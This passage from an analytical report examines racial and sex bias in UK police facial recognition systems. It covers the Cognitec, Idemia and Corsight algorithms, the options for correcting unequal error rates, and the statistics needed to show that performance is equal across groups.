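The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said that meaningful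 oversight depends on timely publication of relevant research. Neither regulator could have challenged the 2024 reversal when it happened, because the test results behind it were not public.

The ICO continued to press the police in August 2026, urging forces to improve how they govern the data used in face recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

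### The replacement algorithm

Part of the problem was the age of the software. The PND was running version 5.5 of the Cognitec product when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A manager at Cognitec, the supplier, said upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias, but the laboratory did not test the newer version.

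The Home Office bought an algorithm from Idemia instead of upgrading. Idemia was one of the suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups in NIST's 2019 tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and design. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The highest score for a wrong face was 3,051, and the lowest for a right one was 3,981. Any threshold between the two gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group, so the laboratory judged the algorithm equitable in that range.

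Outside the range, Idemia's error rates again differ between groups. Its differences in false positives are much smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold where Idemia's overall FPIR was 2.0%, its FPIR was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people, a ratio of 1.6. Cognitec's ratio was 138 at a similar overall FPIR of 2.7%. Idemia's differences in misses, however, are about as large as Cognitec's. At a threshold where Idemia found 90.0% of people overall, it found 95.2% of Asian people and 85.1% of Black people, a gap of 10.1 percentage points. Cognitec's gap was 11.0 points at its 0.9 threshold, where it found 91.9% of people overall.

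The perfect range may not exist on the PND. A search of 19 million photographs will usually find a wrong face that scores higher than any wrong face among 180,000, and blurred search pictures lower the scores of correct matches. The two ranges of scores could then overlap, and the police would again have to trade misses against false matches. The laboratory warns that operators may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

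The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the results will inform the recommended settings, but that the police can consider later changes to those settings "as a matter of operational policy". The NPCC's 2024 reversal was such a change. Buying a better algorithm therefore does not guarantee that the police will run it at a setting that treats groups equally.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that forces were still using Cognitec during the inspection, but the PND may have switched algorithms since then.

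### What the inspectors found

When the Home Office published the Cognitec results, it said that trained operators and investigating officers had always checked every possible match, and that these checks reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the searches. Human review matters more at a low threshold, because the software returns more wrong faces for people to reject.

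HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026. According to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Operators had also submitted unsuitable pictures, including blurred ones and ones with several faces, and forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

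These findings weaken the Home Office's defence but do not show how often human review fails. Inspectors found only a few cases of inappropriate action, and the quoted passages do not compare groups. A reviewer who rejects nine in ten wrong faces from every group would reduce false matches for everyone but leave the ratio between groups unchanged. To defend a low threshold on the grounds of human review, the police would need to measure how often reviewers reject wrong candidates from each group. The laboratory's tests do not provide this measurement because they excluded human review.

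Poor records would make that measurement difficult. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in its article on the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), that police do not always log their searches. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said people could therefore become suspects without learning why. Fussey noted that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems, and that the inspectors had found investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without question. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, said the police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

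Meanwhile the police search more and get more possible matches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that HMICFRS urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the PND before closing any investigation. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the NPCC raised the threshold in 2024, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches. The increase could reflect better pictures, a larger database or a lower threshold, and outsiders cannot tell which while the threshold remains secret.

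The inspectors said that the law had not kept up with the technology and that "there is no comprehensive statutory framework" for its use. A week earlier, the government had said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would introduce one. Under the plan, a new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

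## What to do when no setting meets the condition

Suppose an operator has measured each group's error rates at every usable match threshold, and none of the thresholds meets the parity condition. The operator should first try changes that reduce errors for the badly served group. Changes that shift errors onto other people come later, and giving up the system comes last:

| Option | Main cost |
|---|---|
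| 1. Narrow the use or shrink the database | The system finds fewer people |
| 2. Replace or retrain the algorithm | Money, delay and a new round of testing |
| 3. Correct scores by group, or give each group its own threshold | The operator must know each person's group, and the other kind of error may become less equal |
| 4. Randomise some decisions | Chance decides some cases, and the better-served group gets worse results |
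| 5. Relax the lowest-ranked criterion | One group keeps more of the less serious error |
| 6. Do not deploy | Everyone loses whatever good the system would have done |

### Narrowing the use

A smaller database gives each search fewer chances to return a wrong face. Suppose a watchlist holds 1,000 faces from each of two groups, and the false match rate is one in a million within group A and ten in a million within group B. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then about 0.1% for group A and 1% for group B. Removing 90% of the faces from each group cuts these rates to 0.01% and 0.1%. The gap shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but group B still has ten times as many false positives. Shrinking the database can therefore satisfy a limit on the difference between the two rates, but not a limit on their ratio.

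Removing names also means the system can no longer find those people. Some removals sacrifice no legitimate use, such as removing the custody images that British inspectors found police forces should already have deleted.

An operator can also accept only good photographs. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight algorithms on pictures of 4,991 computer-generated people. On passport-style photographs, the groups hardly differed. On simulated CCTV and video, the algorithms made almost no false matches between European faces, but falsely matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean people at double or triple the average rate.

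Results on real faces were less encouraging. Across seven open-source algorithms, the worst group's false match rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the best group's on ordinary photographs, and 3.2 to 3.9 times after Geradts degraded the pictures to CCTV quality. Rejecting poor pictures may therefore narrow the gap only a little, and it rules out many of the searches that investigators most want to run.

Refusing images can also make the test results look better than they should. At its default setting, a commercial system in the study failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in CCTV and video. An operator could meet a parity condition only because the software skipped the faces on which it performed least equally, so the test has to count the images the software refused.

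### Replacing or retraining the algorithm

A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error for the badly served group without making results worse for the others. British police took this approach when they bought the Idemia algorithm. Pleiss and colleagues similarly thought the most meaningful remedy for COMPAS was to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative features.

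A more accurate product can be less equal across groups. The algorithm that did best on Geradts's simulated CCTV stills had the largest differences between groups on video. Geradts converted its scores into likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Using one conversion formula for everybody overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others, and the two extremes differed by a factor of about 6.5. A buyer therefore has to test each new version on every group.

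Retraining is usually up to the supplier. Brown and Russell (2026) explain in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* that faces from groups that are rare in the training data fall in sparse regions of the template space, where the network has learned less about telling people apart. The obvious remedy is to add more of these faces to the training data. Some developers instead train the network to remove demographic information from its templates, but this requires group labels for the training images and can make recognition less accurate.

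### Correcting the scores

If no better algorithm is available, the operator can adjust the scores of the existing one. Suppose different-person pairs have an average score of 0.20 in group A and 0.24 in group B, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 0.10 and 0.12. A match threshold of 0.60 is then four standard deviations above group A's average but only three above group B's. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 3 in 100,000 different-person pairs reach the threshold in group A, and about 135 in 100,000 in group B.

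With group-specific thresholds, the operator keeps 0.60 for group A and uses 0.72 for group B, which is also four standard deviations above that group's average. Both groups then have a false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

Score normalisation does the same thing by changing the scores:

normalised score = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The operator then applies a single threshold of 4 to everyone. A pair that scores 0.66 has a normalised score of 4.6 in group A, which is a match, and 3.5 in group B, which is not. Separate thresholds of 0.60 for group A and 0.72 for group B would give the same decisions, because both correspond to a normalised score of 4.

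The effect on misses depends on the same-person scores. Suppose these average 0.80 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10:

| | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (0.60) | 3 in 100,000 | 135 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Separate thresholds (0.60 and 0.72) | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 21% |

The correction has moved the inequality from false matches to misses. If group B's same-person scores had averaged 0.92, its FNMR at the higher threshold would have been 2.3%, and the correction would have equalised both error rates.

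### What corrections achieve in tests

In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested several corrections on five networks. One compares the enrolled photograph with reference faces from the same group and uses the average and spread of those scores to normalise. They measured inequality with NIST's ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups, combined over false matches and misses, where 1 means the groups have equal rates. On one dataset with four ethnic groups, this correction lowered the combined ratio for four of the five networks, in one case from 4.0 to 1.4, but raised it for the fifth from 1.8 to 2.2. Where they examined the scores closely, gaps between groups had shrunk for false matches and grown for misses, and the combined ratio improved because the change in false matches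 was larger.

Brown and Russell report the two gaps separately. The table gives their results for ArcFace R100, a widely used network, at an overall false match rate of 1%. The RFW dataset has four ethnic groups, and the BFW dataset has eight, defined by ethnicity and sex. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Correction | FMR gap, RFW | FNMR gap, RFW | FMR gap, BFW | FNMR gap, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
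| None | 1.80 | 8.00 | 1.87 | 12.10 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 1.30 | 16.13 | 1.18 | 12.83 |
| Normalisation by group | 1.27 | 17.77 | 1.05 | 13.03 |
| Normalisation by cluster | 1.40 | 9.37 | 1.49 | 12.73 |
| Adaptive calibration (linear) | 1.60 | 6.73 | 1.74 | 11.28 |

On RFW, group-specific thresholds cut the gap in false matches by half a percentage point but doubled the gap in misses. At a stricter false match rate of one in 1,000, they raised the overall share of same-person pairs accepted from 61.7% to 63.9%. But the lowest share for any group fell from 56.9% to 54.6%, which an operator who checked only the overall share would have missed.

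The last two corrections in the table do not use group labels. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) introduced normalisation by cluster in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization*. It sorts faces into clusters of similar templates and adjusts scores cluster by cluster. Adaptive calibration is Brown and Russell's own method. It estimates the probability of a match from the similarity score and the midpoint between the two templates, so the same score can mean a higher probability in one part of the template space than in another. It is the only correction in the table that narrowed all four gaps, though not by much.

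These figures do not predict how a border gate would perform. Even one false match in 1,000 is about 30 times the rate NIST uses for its false match comparisons, and RFW was designed to pair people who look alike.

Geradts tested another label-free correction, which compares each search picture with 600 reference faces of mixed origin and normalises its scores by the 100 highest results. The reference faces give a one-to-one system context similar to what a search algorithm gets from its database. On real faces at CCTV quality, the ratio between the worst and best groups' false match rates fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. But on real surveillance pictures, the same correction made 4% to 7% of different-person pairs count as evidence for a match. A simpler version that used all the reference faces kept that figure to 0.5%. Because a correction can make error rates more equal across groups while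 making the evidence less reliable, it needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

The test should also use the same thresholds as the deployed system. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that the ISO standard recommends one threshold for all groups, and warns that giving each group its own best threshold makes results look fairer than they are.

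### Knowing who belongs to which group

Group-specific corrections need a group label for at least one of the two faces. Linghu and colleagues assume the operator records the label when enrolling a person, so nobody has to classify the face in the new picture. This could work for a watchlist, since most false matches are between people from the same group. It fails for a crime-scene search if the operator has no reliable labels for the people in the database.

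Inferring the label from the photograph introduces new errors. Geradts tried a classifier that was right only 54% of the time, and dropped it as too inaccurate to be useful. Even a good classifier may make too many errors. In the worked example, if the classifier mislabeled one in ten people from group B as group A, group B's false match rate would be about 16 in 100,000, five times the target.

Some people belong to no single category, and broad categories hide differences within them. In the British test of the Cognitec algorithm, Black women had far more false positives than Black men. One threshold for all Black people would be too low for the women or needlessly high for the men. Dividing people by race, sex and age together solves this problem but leaves few photographs in each group for setting a threshold. For this reason, Linghu and colleagues did not test combinations of sex and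 ethnicity.

Using a different threshold for each group may also be illegal. A suspect from group A whose pair scored 0.66 could complain that the police would have ignored the same score for someone from group B. The operator could reply that the score is weaker evidence in group B, so a single threshold does not treat the groups alike either. That is a reasonable moral argument, but Hellman concluded that American law does not allow different thresholds for Black and white people. Normalising the scores by race is unlikely to avoid the legal problem, because it produces the same decisions.

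Geradts rejects calibration by group for court evidence. The forensic laboratory would have to know and verify the suspect's group and use demographic labels when calculating the evidence, and in these tests the method did not improve overall performance. Corrections that don't need labels are easier to defend, even if they achieve less.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

In 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a method for giving groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, a combination they called equalised odds. Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020) explain the geometry in *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*. Each threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. A system that chooses at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their two points. A system that ignores the scores and flags people at random has equal true and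 false positive rates, which puts it on the diagonal of the graph. By mixing these methods, the operator can give a group any pair of rates between its curve and the diagonal, and so can choose a pair that both groups can reach.

Suppose the system finds 80% of listed people in group B at an FPIR of 2%, and could find 90% in group A at an FPIR of 1%. To equalise the groups, the operator lowers group A's threshold until its TPIR is 96% and its FPIR is 2.4%. The system then discards one in six of group A's alerts at random, which brings the rates to 80% and 2%. Group A now has twice as many false alerts and twice as many misses as it could have had, and group B's results are unchanged.

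Pleiss and colleagues raised two objections to their own fix, which randomly withholds predictions to keep scores calibrated. It makes the system strictly worse for one group, and it harms that group's members unevenly because only some of them lose their predictions. They expected most practitioners to object to random decisions in health care or criminal justice, and wrote that the resulting errors "will always be tragic to the individuals whom they affect".

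Both objections apply to the discarded alerts. If the system correctly matched a missing child and the alert was then discarded at random, the police could not give the parents a reason related to their child. Lotteries are a fair way to share something scarce among people with equal claims, but discarding this alert gives no one else the help that the child loses.

### The levelling-down objection

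Levelling down means making one group worse off to achieve equality, without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a cancer-screening system that misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital can first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but requires more scans. If a gap remains when any more extra scans would be unacceptable, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. That would leave more white patients with undiagnosed cancer without helping any Black patients.

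A rule that requires only equality permits this because it doesn't set a level of performance. Developers usually look for the most accurate system that satisfies the rule, and they lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the system is least sure about in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this happen with two popular fairness toolkits. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the share of positive cases found in every group. Either result would look like progress in a report that gives only the gap between groups.

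The Cognitec algorithm shows how easily this could happen in face recognition. At a threshold of 0.8, Black people had far more false positives than White people. The police could equalise the two rates by lowering the threshold for White people to between 0.70 and 0.75. About one in 18 searches for White people who are not in the database would then return a wrong face, instead of one in 2,500. The police would find slightly more White suspects, but Black people would be no safer from false matches.

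Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down when one group has an unfair advantage in competing for something scarce, such as funding for college sports, or when it puts temporary pressure on an unjust institution. Accuracy is not scarce in this way, because one person's correct result does not leave fewer for others.

### Floors and minimax fairness

The fifth option is to stop requiring equality on the lowest-ranked criterion. In the worked example, an operator who ranks false matches first could use separate thresholds and accept unequal misses, but group B's FNMR of 21% may be too high to accept. The condition therefore still needs a limit on the relaxed criterion. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a floor, a minimum level of performance for every group. Making performance worse for the best-served group does not help a system reach a floor. But a floor permits any gap above it,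 so a supplier that has reached it for every group has no further reason to help the group that is still behind.

Minimax fairness instead chooses the system whose worst-served group has the lowest error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that no group has a higher error under minimax fairness than under equal error rates. If the best system with equal error rates has an error of 12% for every group, the minimax system has an error of at most 12% for every group. To find such a system, they train models in rounds, each time giving more weight to the groups with the highest error. The finished system picks at random among the models from all the rounds, so chance may affect individual decisions here too.

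Minimax has a useless solution when it is applied to only one kind of error, because a system that never reports a match has no false positives in any group. The operator therefore has to limit one kind of error while minimising the other. With three or more groups, several systems may tie for the best worst-group result. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes breaking the tie by minimising the error of the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on.

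Parity, a floor and minimax can each select a different setting. In this invented example, all four settings have an FPIR of 0.1% for both groups, and each group has 1,000 people on the watchlist:

| Setting | TPIR, group A | TPIR, group B | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 88% | 93.5% | Highest average |
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 93% | Floor of 90%, then highest average |
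| 3 | 92% | 91% | 91.5% | Minimax |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 88% | Exact parity |

Moving from setting 1 to setting 4 is pure levelling down, because the system misses 110 more listed people from group A and finds no more from group B. A tolerance of one percentage point would avoid this, because setting 3 would then pass as well. The choice between settings 2 and 3 is harder, since setting 3 finds ten more people from group B and 40 fewer from group A. Someone who gives priority to the worst-served group would choose setting 3, and someone who thinks 90% is good enough would choose setting 2.

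A floor can also reject every setting. If the floor were 92%, none of the four would pass and the operator could not deploy the system. Minimax always selects a setting, even when all of them are bad, because it only compares them with one another. It can help a buyer choose between systems, but deciding whether to deploy at all requires a floor.

### Not deploying

If no setting reaches the floor for every group, the operator should not use the system. The harm from not using it depends on what happens instead. Bystanders lose nothing if the police do not scan a crowd for suspects, but a missing child may stay missing for longer without a face search. At a passport gate, staff would keep checking faces themselves, and they may also make more mistakes with some groups than others. The operator should compare the system with existing practice by measuring the same types of error for each group.

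Refusing to deploy a useful system is a form of levelling down, since it denies the benefit to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a case in which levelling down served a purpose. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to any couples until the courts had settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. Gay and lesbian couples understood the temporary suspension as support for their claim. Refusing to deploy a system can work similarly if the supplier loses sales until its product serves every group well enough.

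## How much evidence shows that performance is equal

Parity rules, floors and minimax all refer to true error rates, which a test can only estimate. Somebody has to decide when the estimates are good enough to conclude that a system meets the chosen rule. Essex Police in England faced that decision after two studies of its live face recognition system appeared to contradict each other.

The force began scanning crowds in August 2024 with Apollo 4, an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. The force set the match threshold at 55 on a scale from 1 to 100 and used watchlists of about 2,000 faces. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the scanning, reports 76 deployments, 2.6 million faces scanned, 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests.

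### Two studies of one algorithm

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past cameras on Essex Police vans in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold, the system identified only 50.7% of the people it should have, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women. Its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, and the difference between Black participants and all others was statistically significant. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) puts the difference between Black participants and everyone else at 27%. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Matt Bland, one of the researchers, thought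 a Black offender's greater chance of being identified needed further investigation.

The second study is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the algorithm on video of the same 401 volunteers whose pictures it used to test the Police National Database. The video showed them walking through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, usually ten times each. At threshold 55, TPIR was 89.3%, and the laboratory expected an FPIR of about 0.017% with 18,000 faces on the watchlist. The earlier example of a watchlist with equal error rates used these two figures. TPIR was highest for Black men and lowest for White men, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups and judged the algorithm equitable at that threshold.

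The force stopped scanning on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to the Cambridge findings and to three false alerts in the previous nine days, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* mentions only the findings. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the data protection regulator.

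The studies differ most in how many people the system found, and test conditions probably explain much of the difference. The National Physical Laboratory used footage from bright summer days and custody-style photographs that staff took on the same day as the walks. Staff asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own cameras in February. Even within the laboratory's footage, TPIR ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

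The county's ethics committee told Essex Police not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force did not explain the difference in the account it later published.

The gap between groups also depends on the overall recognition rate. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm recognised Black volunteers on 90.8% of their walks and White volunteers on 87.6%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. When a system recognises nearly everybody, higher scores can raise a group's rate only slightly. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference in scores that produced this gap near 89% would produce a gap of about 7 points near 50%. The Cambridge gap was about ten points, so the two studies may have measured a similar tendency under different conditions.

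### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those in the data if the groups did not differ. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The National Physical Laboratory got a p-value of 0.15 for differences in TPIR at threshold 55 among the six combinations of ethnicity and sex.

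The laboratory therefore could not rule out either equal or unequal performance. A test with a dozen volunteers would find no significant difference in almost any system, so if "not significant" counts as a pass, a supplier can improve its chances of passing by running a smaller test.

The laboratory's averages show how much doubt remains. TPIR was 94.3% for Black men, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and 86.5% for White men, with a standard error of 2.1. The following comparison is not in the laboratory's report, but its figures allow anyone to make it:

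z = (94.3 − 86.5) ÷ √(1.4² + 2.1²) = 7.8 ÷ 2.52 = 3.1

A gap of 3.1 standard errors has a p-value of about 0.002. That overstates the evidence, because comparing the highest of six groups with the lowest will tend to show a large gap by chance. Six groups make 15 pairs, so the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 15. The result is between 0.03 and 0.04, still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

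Even the corrected result is fragile. A standard test comparing six groups assumes that individual results vary equally in every group, but the results for Black men varied only about half as much as those for White men. With a single pooled estimate of the variation, the gap falls to 2.5 standard errors and the corrected p-value rises to about 0.2. The laboratory also notes that more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest TPIR, so conditions on that day explain part of the gap. White men may well be harder for this algorithm to recognise, but the test does not establish whether they are or by how much.

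### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that performance differs between two groups by at least the tolerance unless the data make that implausible. The tester fixes the tolerance in advance, measures the gap, and adds and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% confidence interval. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. If the true gap equals the tolerance, the system wrongly passes at most 5% of the time.

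Applied to the laboratory's figures for TPIR at threshold 55, the method gives these results:

| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | 90% interval | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.9 | −1.1 to 4.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Black minus White | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.7 | Fail | Pass |
| Black men minus White men | 7.8 | 3.6 to 12.0 | Fail | Fail |

The laboratory described the differences by sex and by ethnicity as not significant. Its data show that men and women are within five points of each other, but are insufficient to establish whether the same is true of Black and White people. More volunteers would narrow the intervals, so the supplier of a system that really is equal has a reason to pay for a larger test.

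If a condition covers several groups, every pair of groups has to pass. The tolerance can also be a ratio. The algorithm missed White volunteers 1.35 times as often as Black volunteers, with a 90% interval from 0.97 to 1.88, so the test rules out a twofold difference, but it doesn't rule one out between White men and Black men, for whom the ratio was 2.4.

### Ten walks by one person

Most formulas for standard errors assume that trials are independent, but ten walks by the same volunteer are not. The system may miss someone every time because their reference photograph is poor or they wear a sunhat all afternoon. In the extreme case where a volunteer's ten walks always give the same result, they provide no more information than one walk.

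If each person walks m times, and ρ is the correlation between two walks by the same person, the number of independent trials that the test is worth is:

effective number = total walks ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The National Physical Laboratory correctly accounted for this by calculating a rate for each volunteer before comparing volunteers, so its standard errors reflect differences between people. Those errors imply that ρ is about 0.27 and that the 3,988 walks measured TPIR only about as precisely as 1,200 independent walks would have.

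The Cambridge study also observed the same people repeatedly, with 2,251 observations of 188 actors, or about 12 each. If all the observations were independent, a ten-point gap between Black participants and the rest would be about four standard errors from zero. If each actor's walks were as alike as the laboratory's, the gap would be only about two standard errors, or barely significant. The Cambridge result is therefore weaker evidence than its number of observations suggests.

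### When errors are too rare to compare

In live scanning, false alerts are the first error to equalise, and they are the error on which both studies have the least evidence. At threshold 55, against a list of 180,000 faces, the National Physical Laboratory recorded seven false alerts, from one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman triggered five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. Without her data, the FPIR for Black women would have been zero.

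Of the 279 Black and White volunteers, two set off false alerts, and both were Black. If ethnicity made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in six when two volunteers set off alerts. The laboratory said that it had too few alerts to reveal a difference.

Lower thresholds produce more false alerts and a clearer difference between groups. At a threshold of 45, 27 people set off 48 false alerts, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 3.52% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for White volunteers. The differences were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. The lack of a significant difference at 55 is weak evidence that performance is equal, since it may only reflect how few false alerts there were.

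The Cambridge researchers saw six false identifications. Four were of Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If the six were independent, chance would produce four or more false identifications of Black people about one time in 30. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Essex Police state that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge count or with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

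### What a test with no errors proves

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. By this rule, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a false alert to show that the false alert rate is below one in 1,000.

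Jennings describes an acceptance test in July 2024 in which police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities tried out the system. The test produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, and the force took this to mean that 45 was safe, though it chose 55 to be more cautious. The laboratory later estimated that the false alert rate at 45 was one in 8,300 for a list of 1,800 faces, and that the rate for Black women was about four times the average. At such rates, a few hundred walks past the camera would almost certainly produce no false alerts, so the acceptance test could not have revealed the higher rate for Black women.

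The laboratory also called the algorithm equitable at thresholds of 61 and above, because it saw no false alerts there. For Black women, it based that result on about 600 walks. Even if the walks were independent, the false alert rate against the list of 180,000 could be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three. On 26 August 2025, the day Essex paused, the system gave a score of 75.46 to a passer-by who was not on the watchlist. The matched picture was a side view of a missing child, a much harder image than the laboratory's custody-style photographs.

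### How many errors a comparison needs

For a tolerance written as a ratio, the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many errors the tester observes. If R is the largest ratio the condition allows, the number of errors needed in each group is about:

errors per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ (ln R)²

The first number in brackets sets the chance of wrongly passing an unequal system at 5%. The second gives a truly equal system an 80% chance of passing. The last column of the table converts errors into people walking past a camera, at the laboratory's estimate of one false alert in 5,700 for a list of 18,000:

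| Largest ratio allowed | Errors per group | Independent passes per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 86,000 |
| 2 | 36 | 205,000 |
| 1.5 | 105 | 600,000 |
| 1.25 | 344 | 2 million |

With a twofold tolerance, error counts of 36 and 45 from the same number of passes would satisfy the test, and counts of 36 and 60 would fail it. To show only that one named group's error rate is no more than twice the other's, a tester would need 26 errors per group instead of 36.

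Testers cannot recruit 205,000 volunteers from each group, but they can get more errors from fewer people by using a huge watchlist and a low threshold. At a threshold of 45 and with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the average false alert rate was 1.2%, so getting 36 errors would take about 3,000 independent passes. The tester then has to assume that the ratio between the groups' error rates is similar at the threshold the police use, but in the laboratory's test of the Cognitec algorithm, that ratio changed greatly with the threshold.

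Miss rates are much easier to compare across groups than false alert rates. At a miss rate of 11%, observing 36 misses takes about 340 independent passes per group, or roughly 1,100 walks if each volunteer walks ten times. A deployment condition can therefore reasonably require proof that miss rates are nearly equal. For false alerts, it is more realistic to set a cap and require proof that every group meets it.

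### The same threshold with a longer watchlist

The National Physical Laboratory in effect used such a cap. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that FPIR should be below one in 1,000 in most operations. The laboratory treated a significant difference between groups as unfair if the group with the highest FPIR exceeded that limit.

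At threshold 50, Black women had the highest FPIR, at 2.67% against the full list of 180,000. The laboratory scaled this down to 0.267% for 18,000 faces and 0.027% for 1,800. It judged the algorithm not equitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. Because the software and threshold were the same in both cases, a certificate that states only a threshold is incomplete.

The laboratory tests whether a difference between groups is significant before it checks whether the worst group is over the limit, and this order leaves a gap in its standard. At threshold 55 the difference was not significant, so the second step did not apply. But Black women's expected FPIR with 18,000 faces was 0.083%, just under the limit of 0.1% (one in 1,000), and the standard error was as large as the estimate. The true rate could easily be above the limit.

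Essex's lists are much shorter. With 2,000 faces, the same estimate is about 0.009%, or one in 11,000, and even several times that rate would be within the limit. The evidence therefore supports the claim that false alerts at Essex's settings are rare for every group in the test, but not that they are equally rare.

Both claims also depend on the makeup of the watchlist, which the laboratory balanced by ethnicity. Essex Police (2026) say in their policy on live scanning that they do not routinely record the race or sex of people on their watchlists, so they cannot check how far their lists differ from the laboratory's.

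### A threshold from another company's software

Before either study, Essex relied on evidence about a different product. In its earlier equality assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to make false positive rates equitable. Biometric Update traced that figure to the National Physical Laboratory's test of software from NEC, which the police in London and South Wales use. A safe setting for NEC's software is not evidence that the same setting is safe for Corsight's. The laboratory later judged Corsight's algorithm equitable at 60 as well, but the force did not have that result when it wrote its assessment.

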